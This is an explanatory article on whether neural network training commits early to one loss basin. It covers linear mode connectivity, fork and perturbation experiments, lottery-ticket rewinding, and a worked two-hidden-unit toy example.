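# Does neural network training commit early to one solution? Basins, path dependence and the evidence

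## What does it mean for training to settle into one basin?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the function do a task well, such as labeling photographs correctly. The search starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time, over thousands of steps or many more. A great many settings of the weights do the task about equally well, and two runs that differ only by chance normally end at different settings.

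In a common picture of neural network training, a run wanders at first and then drops into a "basin", a region of good solutions that it does not leave again. Which basin a run ends up in matters in practice, because engineers who merge two trained networks by averaging their weights need both to be in the same basin, while those who pool the predictions of several networks often want them in different ones. The picture combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false, so a few definitions are needed to separate them.

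### The search

The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on the training examples, where θ is the full list of the network's weights. We can picture L as a surface, called the loss landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as its height.

Gradient descent walks downhill on this surface. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes a short way in the opposite direction:

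θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a smooth curve called gradient flow, which theorists like because they can analyse it with calculus.

At each step, practitioners compute the gradient on a new small random sample of the training data, called a minibatch, because using all the data would take too long. They often also alter the examples at random, for instance by cropping or flipping images. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat all this as noise that pushes each run along a different path even when the starting weights are identical. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, add that repeating a computation on the same hardware does not always give exactly the same numbers. Training noise includes all of these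 sources but not the initialization, the random draw of the starting weights. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so runs with different seeds differ only by chance.

### The loss barrier

Take two finished networks of the same design, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. Mixing them weight by weight, in proportions α and 1−α, gives a new network αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂. Nobody trained it, but it has a loss that one can measure. As α goes from 0 to 1 the mixtures trace the straight line between the two networks, and the loss barrier is

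B = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1−α)L(θ₂) ]

The two subtracted terms describe a straight line from one network's loss to the other's. B is the greatest height of the loss landscape above that line.

Frankle and colleagues measured classification error instead of loss, and subtracted the plain average of the two endpoints. This average gives the same result as the baseline above when the two networks are equally good, but otherwise it can produce a hump where there is none. For example, if the loss climbs evenly from 0 to 0.4, the formula above gives 0, while subtracting the plain average gives 0.2. Experiments on this subject mostly compare networks of nearly equal quality, so the choice makes little difference.

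Two networks have linear mode connectivity if there is no barrier between them ("mode" means a trained solution). In practice, a small barrier counts as none. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and treated a rise in error of under 2% as zero. Mode connectivity without the "linear" is a weaker property, which requires only that some low-loss path, straight or curved, joins the two networks. Linear mode connectivity is much rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), it typically appears either when two networks share the early part of their training or when someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other.

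### Two meanings of "basin"

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, define a basin as a convex set of weights (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) with nearly constant loss inside and higher loss just outside. They say the literature uses the word loosely for any area of low loss. Their definition requires straight lines because earlier experiments had found curved low-loss paths between any pair of solutions, so allowing curves would put every solution in the same basin. Put simply, a basin is a low-loss region within which the straight line between trained networks stays at low loss.

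A zero barrier between two networks is good evidence, but not proof, that they share a basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that three networks can have low loss along each side of the triangle they form and still have higher loss in the middle.

The other meaning comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given search process ends at the same solution. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, work through about the simplest possible case, a network with two weights w₁ and w₂ whose product should equal a positive number σ. If the weights start equal and positive, gradient flow takes each to √σ, and if they start equal and negative, it takes each to −√σ. Among equal starts, each solution's basin of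 attraction is a half-line. A basin of attraction depends on both the landscape and the search process, so a different optimizer can change it, whereas a basin in the plain sense depends only on the landscape.

### Commitment, path dependence, irreversibility

Early commitment is the claim that a run's final basin is settled well before the run ends. The standard test is the fork experiment: train one network to step k, copy it, finish training the copies under different training noise, and measure the barrier between them. If there is no barrier, noise after step k no longer affects which basin the run reaches. Frankle and colleagues remark that this is trivially true at the last step, when no training remains, so the only interesting question is how small k can be. The claim also depends on the size of the disturbance, because a network that ordinary training noise cannot move to another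 basin may well move under a stronger disturbance.

Path dependence is a broader idea. The Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, and the same idea applies to the weights. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the ways earlier training can affect later steps. Many optimizers keep running averages of earlier gradients, and the sampler determines the order of the examples. The weights themselves also reflect the order of past updates, because small updates do not commute, so applying update A and then B can produce different weights from applying B and then A.

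Early commitment and path dependence do not imply each other. If all basins held the same function, a run could commit to one at step 100 without the choice affecting the network's behaviour. Conversely, a network that learns task A and then forgets it while learning task B depends heavily on the order of its training, even though it did not commit to a solution early.

A still stronger claim is that the choice is irreversible, meaning that later training cannot undo it. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) illustrates the kind of evidence this claim needs. Two networks start from identical weights. One trains on data A and then B, the other on B and then A, and both then train on the same data C, with the same batches in the same order and the same optimizer settings. Because both networks finish on the same data, any remaining difference between them can't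 be explained by what they saw last. Traces of the early order persisted through phase C. The paper claims this only for the stretch of training it measured, which is appropriate because the difference could still fade later or be removed by a stronger intervention.

### A network with two hidden units

A very small example shows how far apart these ideas can come. The network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Two weights a = (a₁, a₂) carry the input to the hidden units, and two more, b = (b₁, b₂), carry the result to the output. There is nothing else in it, so the output is (a·b)x, where a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. With a single training example, input 1 and desired output 1, the loss is

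L = (a·b − 1)²

Wendin and Altafini treat the same network with half this loss, which only changes the speed at which training runs.

Every pair of vectors with a·b = 1 is a perfect solution. Two examples are a = b = (1,0) and a = b = (−1,0). Both networks compute the same function, output = input, because the minus signs in the second cancel. Their midpoint has all four weights at zero, so it outputs zero for every input and has loss 1. The barrier between the two networks is therefore 1.

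A rotation also connects the two solutions, with a = b = (cos φ, sin φ) and φ running from 0 to 180 degrees. At every angle a·b = cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, so the loss is zero along the whole path. The two solutions therefore have mode connectivity but lack linear mode connectivity. Among settings with a = b, the landscape is a circular valley of radius 1 around a hill of height 1, and the straight line between the solutions goes over the hill.

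The spare second hidden unit connects solutions that would otherwise be separate. With only one hidden unit, the solutions satisfy w₁w₂ = 1 and form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between the curves must pass through a point where a weight is zero and the loss is 1. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that the solutions of two-layer linear networks split into two pieces in the same way at any width, provided that all layers have equal width and the data have full rank.

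Which solution does training find? Under gradient flow the weights obey

da/dt = 2(1 − a·b) b and db/dt = 2(1 − a·b) a

Let u = (a + b)/2 be the average of the two vectors and v = (a − b)/2 half their difference. Adding and subtracting the equations gives

du/dt = 2(1 − a·b) u and dv/dt = −2(1 − a·b) v

The rate of change of u is a number times u itself. So u can grow or shrink, but it can never turn. If training starts with a = b, then v is zero and stays zero, and the run moves straight out from near the centre until u has length 1. The direction of u at the start picks the point on the circle where the run ends. Among starts with a = b, the basin of attraction of each solution is therefore the ray that runs from the centre through it. (A run that starts with u exactly zero gets stuck at the centre, but a random start has no chance of landing there.)

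The plain sense of basin divides the same valley quite differently. Take two solutions on the circle, θ degrees apart. The midpoint of the line between them has length cos(θ/2), and the barrier works out at

B = sin⁴(θ/2)

The barrier is 1 for opposite points and tiny for near neighbours. If we count anything under 0.02 as no barrier, solutions up to about 44 degrees apart share a basin. For three solutions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the barrier is 0.014 between each neighbouring pair and 0.17 between the outer two. The middle solution therefore shares a basin with each of the others, but those two don't share one with each other. Because basins on this circle have no edges, it is safest to use "in the same basin" to describe a pair of networks at a given tolerance.

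Barriers in this network can also be far higher than 1. The weights a = (10,0), b = (0.1,0) solve the task, and so do the same vectors swapped. Halfway between these two solutions, a·b is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues prove that in a wide class of networks such barriers have no upper limit, even between solutions joined by a zero-loss path. Ordinary training rarely reaches such lopsided solutions. Gradient flow keeps the difference |a|² − |b|² constant, so a run that starts with small weights in both layers ends with the layers nearly in balance. An earlier paper, *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022), finds that common initialization methods keep such quantities within a narrow range, so training cannot reach most of the solution set.

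### The same nudge, early and late

Suppose the network starts at a = b = (0.1, 0). Without any disturbance, it ends at (1, 0). We can disturb it once by adding (0, 0.1) to both a and b, let training finish, and compare the result with the undisturbed run.

At the start of training, the nudge moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1), turning them by 45 degrees. Training preserves this angle, so the run ends at about (0.71, 0.71). The barrier between this solution and the undisturbed one is sin⁴(22.5°), or about 0.021. At the end of training, the same nudge moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), a turn of only 5.7 degrees. A little more training brings the length back to 1, and the barrier is then about 0.000006, roughly 3,500 times smaller than for the early nudge.

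| Length of a and b when the nudge comes | Turn in the final solution | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 45° | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 18.4° | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 11.3° | 0.00009 |
| 1 (end) | 5.7° | 0.000006 |

Training loses most of its sensitivity to nudges early. The undisturbed run reaches length 0.3 in roughly a quarter of the time it needs to reach 0.99, and at length 0.3 the barrier from a nudge has fallen more than thirtyfold.

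This happens because the weights have grown, so a sideways push of fixed size turns them by a smaller angle. No barrier has formed behind the run. If the push were proportional to the current weights, it would turn them by the same angle at any time, and the effect would disappear. How disturbances are scaled therefore matters in real experiments too. Kwok and colleagues scale theirs to the size of the network's weights at initialization, which is the fixed-size convention used in the table.

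The toy network commits early, because the same disturbance matters less the later it comes. Its final weights are path dependent, since changing the timing of a nudge changes where they end, but its behaviour is not, because every solution computes output = input. The commitment is also reversible. More training on the same loss will never turn u back, but the valley floor is level, so almost any new pressure can move the network along it. For example, if the loss gains a faint penalty on the distance of (a, b) from (0,1), a network that had finished at (1,0) slides a quarter of the way round the circle without crossing the hill.

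### Where real networks differ

Training noise cannot push this network's weights sideways as the nudge did. The loss on any example depends on the weights only through a·b, so each minibatch can change the length of u but not its direction. From a start with a = b and a small learning rate, a fork experiment would show no barrier even at step 0. In a real network, the inputs have many components and different examples pull the weights in different directions, so the noise itself pushes the weights sideways.

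Real networks also apply a nonlinear function at each hidden unit, commonly the ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Rotating the hidden units then generally changes what the network computes. Zhao and colleagues show that for ReLU networks these rotations are no longer symmetries, while positive rescaling and reordering of the neurons still are. The circular valley has no direct counterpart here, so the curved paths between real networks need another explanation. The simple equation for u no longer holds either, because the gradient now depends on the state of the hidden units and so, as Wendin and Altafini note, varies with the data in each batch.

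The largest omission is how the solutions behave. Two real networks can agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers from the same starting model and found separate basins whose members followed different rules of thumb on unusual sentences. Some relied on shared words and others on sentence structure. A barrier does not by itself establish that two networks behave differently, since in the toy network a barrier of 1 separates two copies of one function. Networks with no barrier between them can also behave differently. On the handwritten-digit task MNIST, *Flat oceans* (2026) examined the straight lines between networks trained onward from a shared checkpoint. Loss stayed low along the whole length of most of these lines, but the networks' outputs still varied appreciably from one end to the other.

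## How early in training is the final basin fixed?

Frankle and colleagues ran the fork experiment on five standard image classifiers. One was committed from the start of training, two more committed within the first 3%, and the slowest committed a fifth of the way through. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that commitment comes early. They also show that a run commits to a wide region of solutions, and that the measured time of commitment depends on the method used.

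### The fork experiment

Frankle and colleagues forked each network at many steps k and measured the rise in error on the line between the finished copies. For each k they averaged nine results, three runs from each of three initializations, and called the network stable if the average rise was under 2 percentage points. This threshold allows for noise and is about as large as the rises earlier researchers had found along curved low-loss paths.

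When the copies split at step 0, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing in four of the five networks. In the fifth, LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the error rose by less than a percentage point. In the other four, the barrier shrank as the split step k increased and eventually vanished.

The table gives the earliest stable point for each network. An epoch is one pass through the training data. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger and harder set with a thousand classes.

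| Network | Task | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | (untrained) | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

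The number of weights does not explain the order. LeNet and ResNet-20 have about 270,000 weights each, and VGG-16 has over fifty times as many but commits sooner than ResNet-20. Harder tasks go with later commitment in these five networks, but the architecture and training recipe changed along with the task, so we can't tell which of these matters.

These dates are for ordinary training noise, which acts at every step after the fork. A single small nudge is a different test.

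### Giving every copy the full training time

In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barrier is smaller for copies made later, even when every copy is trained for the same number of steps. Frankle and colleagues tested this because late copies in the original experiment had fewer steps left in which to drift apart, which could have shrunk the barrier even if nothing about the network had changed. They gave every copy a full-length run, whatever k was, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

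This concern was minor for these two networks at the steps that matter most, because a copy made at step 2,000 of 63,000 has only 3% less training time. It is more serious for the ImageNet networks, whose copies had 16% to 20% less training time by the point at which the barrier vanished. The control did not include the ImageNet networks.

The networks also became stable well before they finished learning. At that point, ResNet-20 still misclassified a quarter of the test images, and ResNet-50 more than half. The weights of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their random starting values than to their final ones, but those of the two ImageNet networks had already moved most of the way to their final values.

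### Easy and hard examples

The times in the table come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork point that Frankle and colleagues tried. For the three smaller networks, the choice of images made no difference.

In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored each training example by how far a network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label early in training, averaged over ten runs. They then forked networks as before, but measured the barrier separately on the 1,000 easiest examples, the 1,000 hardest and 1,000 random ones. The barrier on the easy examples fell close to zero for very early forks, while the barrier on the hard ones stayed high for much later forks.

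So an average over the whole dataset can hide a large barrier on the hardest images. The 1,000 hardest images are 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If both copies classify all of them correctly and a mixture of the two gets every one wrong, the overall barrier rises by two percentage points, about the level that Frankle and colleagues treated as zero. A run can be committed for most of its data while training noise still determines how it handles the difficult images.

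### A region, not a point

Copies of a network can end up in the same basin and still be far apart. Frankle and colleagues found that two copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 end up separated by more than half the distance that the network travels in its whole training, and they found the same for VGG-16. The separation was about half of the distance travelled for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. All the mixtures of the two copies' weights work about as well as the copies. The distance between copies shrinks smoothly the later they are made, with no sudden drop when the barrier between them disappears.

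Low-loss lines between pairs of copies do not guarantee low loss in the middle of a larger group. Yunis (2026) tested the middle in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints a 2022 coauthored paper. Yunis and colleagues made many copies at each fork, over 300 for one small network, and measured the loss of random mixtures of all of them. The set of all such mixtures is called the convex hull of the copies.

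When the copies forked late enough in training, nearly every random mixture of them had a lower training loss than the nearest copies. Random nudges away from a copy almost always raised the loss, so the region was not flat in every direction. The earliest fork that produced such a hull came long before the loss levelled off, and often before it had halved. The hull also had many dimensions. P points can span at most P − 1 independent directions, and the copies spanned all of them, with no sign of reaching a limit.

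Yunis also measured the share of training examples that every copy in a hull classified correctly. In networks that did not fit the data perfectly, this share was well below the accuracy of a single copy, and the overlap between different hulls was smaller still. Some of this drop is expected when copies make different mistakes. If ten networks are each right on 90% of examples and make independent mistakes, all ten are right together on only 35%. But the result rules out the copies all computing the same function with different weights.

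*Flat oceans*, which reports the most recent forks, examines what copies in the same region have in common. It looks for directions in which the weights can move a long way without changing the network's outputs on a given dataset. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST for 500 epochs, two copies made at epoch 50 shared about 60% of these directions, and copies made at epoch 200 or 250 shared about 75%. Copies also agreed much more than independently trained networks did on which hidden units were active along the line between them.

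These shared directions explain only part of the low-loss line. The part of the gap between two copies that lay along directions harmless to both had about 33% of the gap's full length in fully connected networks and 44% in convolutional ones, so most of the gap runs in directions that could change the outputs. The forks also came too late to show when the networks committed to a basin, because the fully connected networks already classified 99.9% of their training images correctly by about epoch 50.

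### What changes when a run commits

If commitment is a real event in training, something else about the network might change at the same time. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, found one candidate, the tangent kernel. It describes how learning from one example affects the output on another. For a network with a single output, let J(x) be the list of slopes of the output on example x with respect to each weight. The kernel is

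κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

A small gradient step on example x′ changes the output on x by about −η κ(x, x′) g(x′), where η is the learning rate, κ is the kernel, and g(x′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′. If κ is large for two photographs of dogs, training on one also changes the network's output on the other. A network whose kernel never changed would learn like a linear model with fixed features. In theory, extremely wide networks trained with small steps behave this way.

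Fort and colleagues forked ResNet-20 at many points in training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They also tracked how fast the original network's kernel changed, ignoring changes in its overall size. The barrier between copies and the kernel's rate of change both started high and fell together. Within two to three epochs, the barrier was near zero and the kernel was changing at a low, steady rate. Under one training recipe, the barrier took up to five epochs to disappear. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 2,000 steps for ResNet-20, which is about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

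The authors call the first phase chaotic because small differences in training noise during that phase lead to different basins. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, so learning rate cuts did not cause the slowdown. Other convolutional networks gave similar results.

To test how much the kernel had learned by a given epoch, they also trained a network normally up to that point, froze its kernel, and finished training with the frozen version. Freezing the kernel after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the error they got with the kernel at initialization. To match normal training, they had to wait until epoch 30 to 90 out of 200. The basin is therefore fixed well before the network has finished learning useful features.

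This is a correlation, and many things change quickly at the start of training. The network with two hidden units from the previous section becomes less sensitive to nudges as it trains, even though its kernel does not change at all by the measure that Fort and colleagues used. The kernel is (|a|² + |b|²)xx′, which grows during training but keeps the same pattern across examples.

The two experiments gave different results on how commitment affects behaviour. Fort and colleagues found that copies made later in training classified fewer test images differently, even after allowing for their accuracy, and that this trend continued after the barrier had disappeared. Frankle and colleagues had earlier found no relation between the barrier and the number of disagreements between copies of unpruned networks. In both experiments, copies in the same basin still disagreed on some images.

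Yunis found no noticeable change in the shape of the landscape at the moment of commitment, using two measures. Shape was a more obvious candidate than the kernel because the copies end in a convex region, so the landscape around the run might be expected to become convex, or bowl-shaped, when the run commits. The first measure compared the strongest downward curvature around the current weights with the strongest upward curvature, and there was nearly always a little downward curvature. The second took two possible next steps, computed from different minibatches, and tested whether the loss was convex on the line between them. It nearly always was, usually since before the run had committed.

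The thesis acknowledges that its measurements may have been too sparse to catch a change. But it also cites earlier work in which the loss rises sharply along the straight line from the weights early in training to the weights at the end of the same run. This rise does not fit the picture of a run that enters a bowl-shaped basin early and then descends to the bottom. The weights may still be outside the final basin when the run commits to it, even though ordinary noise can no longer send them to a different one.

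### How the barrier grows after a fork

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, forked ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15. They measured the error between the copies throughout training instead of only at the end.

Copies made at epoch 0 had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout training. Copies made at epoch 1 or 2 at first went downhill together, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge had formed between them, and it remained until training ended at epoch 160. Copies made at epoch 15 had only a small bump between them. So a barrier between finished networks is usually visible long before training ends. Similarly, Frankle and colleagues found that copies of ResNet-20 or VGG-16 split after step 2,000, which had no barrier between them at the end of training, generally had none at any earlier epoch after the split.

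Singh and colleagues compare this to two hikers who get separated on the way down a mountain. If they separate near the top, they may descend on opposite sides. If they separate lower down, only a small ridge can come between them. Consistent with this, copies that forked later finished training with a smaller angle between them. The height of the loss barrier between copies roughly followed a formula based on their distance apart and the curvature around them.

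In this picture there are many ridges of different heights, so commitment is gradual, and each stretch of training rules out some of the remaining outcomes. The date of commitment therefore depends on the threshold, and one stricter than 2 points would give later dates for the same runs. The other forks also suggest a gradual narrowing, since copies made later share more of their harmless directions and disagree on fewer images.

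### Pruning and rewinding

The fork experiment also helped with a puzzle about pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network. Engineers can often delete 90% of the weights and lose no accuracy after a little more training. But if they train such a sparse network from scratch, it usually does worse than the full one. In 2019, Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a randomly initialized network already contains a sparse subnetwork that could reach full accuracy if trained by itself.

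To find a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy, researchers train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at step 0, and train again. They may repeat this cycle several times. The method worked for small networks but not for larger ones. For example, ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, and did no better than when weights were deleted at random.

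Frankle and colleagues ran forks on these subnetworks and found that, at the most extreme levels of pruning, the ones that reached full accuracy were the stable ones. They then rewound the surviving weights to their values at a slightly later step k instead of to step 0. The subnetworks that had failed now reached full accuracy at about the same k at which they became stable.

| Network | Accuracy lost when rewound to step 0 | Subnetwork stable from | Full network stable from |
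|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3.2 points | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16 | 2.8 points | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.4 points | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 points | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

For ResNet-20, rewinding to a late enough step cut the subnetwork's error from about 11% to 8.5%, close to the full network's 8.3%. It also made copies of the subnetwork agree more often. Copies rewound to step 0 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images, half the maximum possible given their error rates. With rewinding to step 1,000, they disagreed on about 350, or 21% of the maximum for their error rates.

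Frankle and Carbin had found that subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 worked even from step 0 with a lower learning rate, or with one raised gradually over the first 30,000 steps. In the new forks, these subnetworks were also stable from step 0.

Instability alone does not harm accuracy, since the full networks are unstable at step 0 and still train well. It may hurt pruned subnetworks because the choice of which weights to keep comes from the end of one particular run. If the subnetwork restarts when noise can still change which solution it reaches, it may head for one that needs some of the deleted weights. Restarting after the solution is fixed would avoid this problem. In ResNet-20, however, stability and full accuracy arrived together only when between about 13% and 51% of the weights remained. Lightly pruned networks can do well without being stable, and below 13% even stable networks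 fell short of full accuracy.

The explanation is also incomplete, because most of the subnetworks in the table became stable well before the full network did. Deleting the right weights seems to narrow the possible outcomes. When the same number of weights were deleted at random, all the networks except LeNet stayed unstable at every rewinding point that Frankle and colleagues tested.

Yunis offers a possible reason. A layer's weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern. In networks for image, speech and language tasks, the strongest components grew fastest, and their patterns settled well before training ended. Forked copies with no barrier between them shared a small number of these strong components and almost nothing else, which would explain how they can be so far apart and still mix well. Networks that shared no early training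 did not share the components, even when they saw the same data in the same order after the fork point. Deleting the smallest weights left the strongest components largely intact, while deleting weights at random damaged them. On this account, good pruning works because it keeps the few components that were fixed early in training. This evidence is only correlational, because the experiments did not alter the strong components alone to see whether the basin changed.

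## How small a disturbance can change the outcome?

A barrier between the copies in a fork experiment could come from one early difference that training magnified, or from thousands of differences that noise added later. Kwok and colleagues separated these possibilities by disturbing a network once and removing all other differences. At the start of training, a tiny change to a single weight was enough to send the run to a different basin. Halfway through, the disturbance had to be roughly a million times larger to have the same effect.

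### One disturbance and no other noise

Kwok and colleagues trained a network to time t, copied it, and changed the weights of one copy. They trained both copies on the same minibatches in the same order, with the same random cropping and flipping, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable results. After training, they measured the loss barrier between the copies. Without a disturbance, the two copies finished identical, so any barrier must come from the change to the weights.

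The disturbed copy starts from

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a random direction about as long as the network's initial weight vector, and σ sets the size of the disturbance. With σ = 0.01, for example, the weights move by about 1% of their initial size. The direction came from one of two sources. A batch perturbation follows the gradient on one extra minibatch, so it points where ordinary training might have gone. A Gaussian perturbation consists of random numbers drawn in the same way as the initial weights, and favours no particular direction.

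This design tests whether training magnifies an existing difference, whereas a fork also keeps adding new ones. The disturbance can also be much smaller or larger than training noise. When Kwok and colleagues matched it to a single step of ordinary noise, the resulting barriers were a lower bound on those from a fork at the same point. A network diverted by one such step will therefore also fail the fork test, but surviving the step doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

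### From one weight to a tenth of the network

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At initialization, batch perturbations with σ = 0.0001 produced large barriers. Kwok and colleagues then applied this perturbation to fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight by about a ten-thousandth of its typical size still caused a barrier. This change is smaller than the rounding differences between repeated runs on ordinary hardware, so fixing the seed does not by itself guarantee that two runs will reach the same basin.

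The same disturbances had a much smaller effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. By the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weights left any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers.

In the network with two hidden units, a late nudge mattered less because the weights had grown. Weight growth is unlikely to explain the drop here, since weights change little in 125 steps. Even at step 2,000, the weights of the ResNet-20 in the fork experiments were still closer to their initial values than to their final ones.

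At initialization, both kinds of perturbation caused high barriers, although the network tolerated Gaussian ones somewhat better. Later in training, the direction of the perturbation mattered more. A fork tests only the directions that training noise happens to take, so the commitment time it gives may not hold for other disturbances.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different initial weight changed by a single bit, the smallest change the computer can store. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when everything random varied, including all the initial weights. A one-bit change altered no predictions in a linear model, which has no hidden layer. With one fully connected hidden layer added, pairs of networks disagreed on 23% of images.

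Yunis used random perturbations to test whether copies share a basin because they share a few strong components in their weight matrices. As the perturbations grew, the barrier rose and the agreement between the strongest components disappeared at the same time. This intervention is better evidence than the earlier correlation, but it changed all the weights, not only the strong components.

### Settings that make training more or less stable

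Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training recipes. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues had asked a similar question in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), with forks at step 0 and mostly in small networks. The table compares the two studies. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Adam is an optimizer that adjusts the step length separately for each weight, and weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

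| Change | Single disturbance (Kwok and colleagues) | Continuing noise (Altıntaş and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer warm-up | more stable | more stable |
| Adam instead of plain gradient descent | less stable | less stable |
| Wide and shallow network | more stable | depth lowers stability |
| Larger batches | more stable in the main text, less stable in the appendix | little effect |
| Weight decay | less stable in the main text, slightly more stable in the appendix | little effect |

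The evidence for the first three rows is fairly solid, but the effects of batch size and weight decay are unsettled because Kwok and colleagues contradict themselves on both.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained eight-layer linear networks on handwritten digits. The error barrier was under 0.1 percentage points with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, but 74 points with Adam, close to random guessing. In a network with one hidden layer, Adam at a high learning rate gave a barrier of 2.9 points, and warm-up over the first 5% of training cut it to 0.2. They also found that sharing weights across an image, as convolutional networks do, made barriers larger, but restricting each unit to a small patch of the image did not, on its own.

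None of the recipes Kwok and colleagues tried made ResNets stable at initialization. Even with the best combination, a wide eight-layer network whose warm-up lasted 20% of training instead of 2%, a disturbance at the start led to barriers.

### Is early training chaotic?

Kwok and colleagues named their paper after the butterfly effect, the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat could eventually change the weather. In a chaotic system, the distance d between two nearby starting points grows roughly as

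d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

with a positive λ, known as the Lyapunov exponent. There is a simple reason to expect this in gradient descent. One step turns a small difference δ between two networks into (I − ηH)δ, where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures. Along a direction with curvature h, the difference is multiplied by 1 − ηh. It grows if h is negative, because the two networks are then rolling down different sides of a ridge. It also grows if h is above 2/η, because each step then overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than the last.

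The network with two hidden units shows the first kind of growth. The hill at the centre of its loss landscape amplified an early sideways nudge from 0.1 to 0.71. Growth stopped on the valley floor, where the landscape is level in the sideways direction.

In ResNet-20, however, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The growth curves for disturbances of different sizes were also nearly identical. If growth had been exponential throughout, a disturbance a thousand times smaller would have led to a final distance a thousand times smaller.

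The curves are still consistent with a short burst of exponential growth in the first steps. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) points out that two networks can't move further apart than the size of the region they occupy, so exponential growth has to level off. One pair of runs from Summers and Dinneen suggests how fast two networks can diverge. After a one-bit change, the gap in accuracy was 0.2 points at the end of the first epoch, 2.3 after the second and 10.4 after the third. By the end of training, the gap had fallen to 0.1 points, although the networks had become different.

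Gradient descent can be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows this for a toy non-convex loss with a large enough learning rate. In real networks, sensitivity to small disturbances may even accompany good training. According to *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), the share of starting points with a positive Lyapunov exponent approaches 100% at about the learning rate where networks reach 90% validation accuracy fastest.

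Early training can therefore fairly be called chaotic, but the term is misleading for the whole run. A chaotic system such as the weather stays sensitive to small disturbances, whereas ResNet-20 lost most of its sensitivity within the first 1% of training.

### The chaos effect and the cone effect

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, with a disturbance of size 10⁻⁷, but compared the two copies at many later times instead of only at the end. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a sizeable barrier appeared only if the disturbance came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after that step. How often the copies disagreed on test images followed a similar pattern. In ResNet-20, the turning point came at around steps 100 to 500. Zhou and colleagues call this early sensitivity the chaos effect.

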